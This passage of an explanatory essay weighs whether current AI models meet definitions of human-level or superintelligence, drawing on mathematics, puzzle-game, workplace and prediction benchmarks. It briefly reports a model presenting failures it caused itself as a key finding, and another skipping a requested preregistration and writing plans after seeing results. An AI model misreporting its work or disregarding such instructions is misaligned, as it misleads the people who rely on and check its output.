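The budget accounts for part of this low score. With more money, Astra solved three more problems, at a cost of over $300 each, but another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. The models also had to write their proofs in Lean, which can take a lot of work. An earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages in mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

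It is hard to compare Astra with people on this test because Bloom chose only problems that people had failed to solve, which gave them a score of zero from the start. Astra solved two of these problems, which is remarkable, but that doesn't show that it is better than people at mathematics. A test made up only of problems that Astra had already got wrong would be unfair to Astra in the same way. A fair comparison would need new problems, and mathematicians would need to work on them for the same 72 hours.

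By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's release of proofs. That is fast progress, but a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed or what they cost. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) argue in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind the benchmark, that such demonstrations therefore can't replace a systematic study.

### Two scores for one model

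ARC-AGI-3, the latest test from ARC Prize, includes a comparison with people. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out what their actions do and what the goal is, and then reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores differ mainly because Astra retained more information in one test than in the other. A *harness* is the program that connects a model to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it selected. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's earlier reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condensed long conversations so that Astra could reuse previous work.

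| How long Astra reasons | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different rows, but the gap is large in every row. The two conditions are a bit like testing someone who has to rely on a diary, then testing the same person with a working memory. The higher score is probably better for comparing models with people, who normally remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The lower one is more useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

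People can solve all of these games, and Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. By that measure, it is more efficient than a typical player. This doesn't make it superhuman, because the comparison is with the median and not with the best players.

### Work that somebody has to accept

Other tests measure the systems against the standard of competent professionals. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The researchers judged the results by the requirements they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

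The work on every one of these tasks would have needed revision if an employee had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person who made this mistake would have misunderstood their own experiment, which is more serious than getting a number wrong.

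The 65% may slightly understate the systems' ability, because Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably. Still, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested, including newer ones, met the standard for employees.

### How accurate are the models inside?

Under the model-building definition, competence at work is only indirect evidence of intelligence. A more direct test is how well a system predicts. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), a news report in Arabic, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked AI companies to adopt a common measure of this kind. The measure is average log loss, the same penalty that earlier separated the forecasters of the biased coin. Researchers often convert it into *perplexity*:

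perplexity = e^(average log loss)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity is a natural measure of intelligence for anyone who thinks intelligence is accurate prediction. But a system can predict well on average and still model particular things badly, like the network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law.

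Current systems still have such weaknesses. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score on a test of factual recall and *hallucination*, the tendency to state falsehoods as facts, but that score was only 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Answers can also vary from one attempt to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of a set of questions about spreadsheets and financial reports correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Neither result includes a human score for comparison.

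### A child and a language model

If intelligence is the *efficiency* of model-building, language models look much less impressive. A child who hears 30,000 words a day, which is a generous estimate, has heard about 110 million words by the age of ten. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of language models from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, roughly 250,000 times as many as the child heard. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the corresponding figures for their latest models.

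The comparison is biased against the model in some ways. The model can write software and explain contract law in dozens of languages, which a ten-year-old can't, so it has learned far more from its text. The child also learns by seeing, touching and moving things, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. In Chollet's terms, the two differ in scope, experience and priors, so the ratio of their word counts doesn't measure their relative intelligence.

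Researchers can make the comparison fairer by giving models less text. In BabyLM, a contest held since 2023, they train language models on no more than 100 million words. The best entries distinguish grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones quite well, so a model doesn't need trillions of words for that part of language. These models store much less information about the world than the large commercial models do.

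In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares guessed in *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* that GPT-5 had memorized a vast number of shallow patterns, whereas a child uses fewer but deeper ones. They gave no measurements to support this, and some newer results count against a simple version of it. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier models at controlling robots, including on tasks for which it had no explicit training. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* that it scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Pure memorization would not help much with new tasks, though the model may have been trained on similar ones.

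### Learning that ends with the conversation

A language model can also learn within a conversation. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra wrote down the rules as it discovered them and invented a shorthand for keeping track of the game. It turned a few observations into a model it could use for planning, which comes very close to meeting the model-building definition.

Astra does not necessarily learn new things faster than people. It began with whatever it had learned about games, rules and puzzles in its enormous training, and a favourable starting point can make even a slow learner look fast, as in the coin example.

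Learning within a conversation also doesn't normally change the network. The new information is only in the text and whatever reasoning the harness preserves, so it is lost when the next conversation starts unless something carries it over. For example, when Epoch AI ran extra attempts at the Erdős problems, Astra solved problem 74 all six times it tried, at costs ranging from $47 to $271. It had to work out a solution again on each attempt, whereas a mathematician would have remembered the first one.

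Developers can give a system notes from earlier conversations, which may be enough for it to remember a customer's preferences. Notes help less with skills that are hard to write down. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's charts, but it still produced a graph too cluttered to communicate much. The models they tried were generally worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined tasks such as coding.

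Most lasting improvement comes from training a new version. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a test of simple arithmetic problems from about five years ago, on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60% and an OpenAI model scored 55%. Now an OpenAI model is solving problems that no mathematician could. OpenAI made this progress by training one network after another, so the learner that improved so quickly was the company, together with its computers and training methods, rather than any single network.

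### Has human-level intelligence already arrived?

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's release as the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Earlier in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI has human-level general intelligence. They point out that we don't expect a generally intelligent person to be an expert in everything or never make mistakes, so we shouldn't expect that of a machine.

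This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a few silly mistakes settle the question. Current systems can also do a much wider range of things than any person can. Genewein and colleagues list feats from 2026, including rewriting a 500,000-line program in another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

A stronger objection is that today's AI systems lack an ordinary person's ability to start a job, remember what happened last week and gradually get better at the work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its total is out of date. Even a total of 90% could be misleading, because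 a worker who was perfect at everything else but formed no new memories would be very hard to employ.

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, takes a position between the two sides. He asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and answers "almost". He had Fable 5.2 choose a research question, find data and write a paper. The paper estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about the same amount when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50.

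Mollick thought on a first reading that the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Fable also hadn't preregistered its methods as he had asked, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results. No human has fully checked the findings. Mollick's examples are informal and he chose them, but they fit Hong and colleagues' finding that the systems do a lot of skilled work and then fail to detect what is wrong with it.

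Much of the dispute is over definitions, so the two sides could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Chen and colleagues ask whether AI systems have a wide range of abilities, and the evidence that they do is strong. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so a single skill that a system can't learn disqualifies it.

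### The verdicts

Under most definitions, superintelligence requires more than human-level intelligence. In this table, "undetermined" means that nobody has made the necessary comparison or that the definition is too incomplete to allow one. The last column refers to the strongest models of November 2026.

| Definition | Chess engine | AlphaFold | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: far surpasses everyone at all intellectual activities | Not met | Not met | Not met |
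| Bostrom: far better than humans in virtually all domains of interest | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Domain-specific superintelligence | Met | Met | Undetermined |
| Predicts far more accurately than people in most domains | Not met | Not met | Undetermined |
| Learns new tasks from far less evidence than people need | Not met | Not met | Undetermined |
| Sutskever: learns any job extremely fast | Not met | Not met | Not met |
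| Far higher Legg-Hutter score than a person | Not met | Not met | Undetermined |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill | Not met | Not met | Undetermined |

A chess engine and AlphaFold each qualify as superintelligent in one domain, but they fail every definition that requires breadth, and neither learns from its work. AlphaFold qualifies only when compared with people who also have to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. It would not be far ahead of a laboratory that can measure the shape directly.

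General-purpose models have the breadth that those two lack, but they don't outperform humans by the required margin. Bostrom's "virtually all" permits some exceptions, so a model with minor weaknesses could still qualify, but planning research and noticing one's own mistakes are too important to count as minor. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models in eleven fields, from chip design to law, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi finds that it solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wants. Such a system also falls short of Good's stricter definition and of DeepMind's requirement that it outdo tens of thousands of experts.

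The best case for calling a general-purpose model superintelligent in one domain is probably in mathematics. OpenAI's Noam Brown says that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". He may be right, but he works for the company that sells the model, and surpassing the best people doesn't necessarily mean being *far* beyond them. Nobody has yet published a contest in which leading mathematicians and a current model work on the same new problems under equal conditions.

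Testing the definitions based on prediction and learning requires similar contests. No one has scored people and models on the same broad set of forecasts, and ARC-AGI-3 compares models with the median player. Sutskever's definition is easier to judge, because a system that forgets each day's work and can't learn a house style from examples can't yet learn every job. The Legg-Hutter score is uncomputable, and whether a model ranks above a person could depend on the choice of reference machine. A contrived reference machine could rank a chess engine first, so the "not met" result for this definition assumes a more natural one.

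The Senate bill's definition is the easiest to meet, because its standard for ability is only that a system match people across most domains. The system must also operate autonomously for long periods, which some systems may already do. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of an AI agent for eight days and produced a working operating system. The bill's remaining condition is that the system may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Test scores can't settle what "plausibly" means, so a regulator would have to decide whether the most capable products now on sale already count as superintelligences under the bill.
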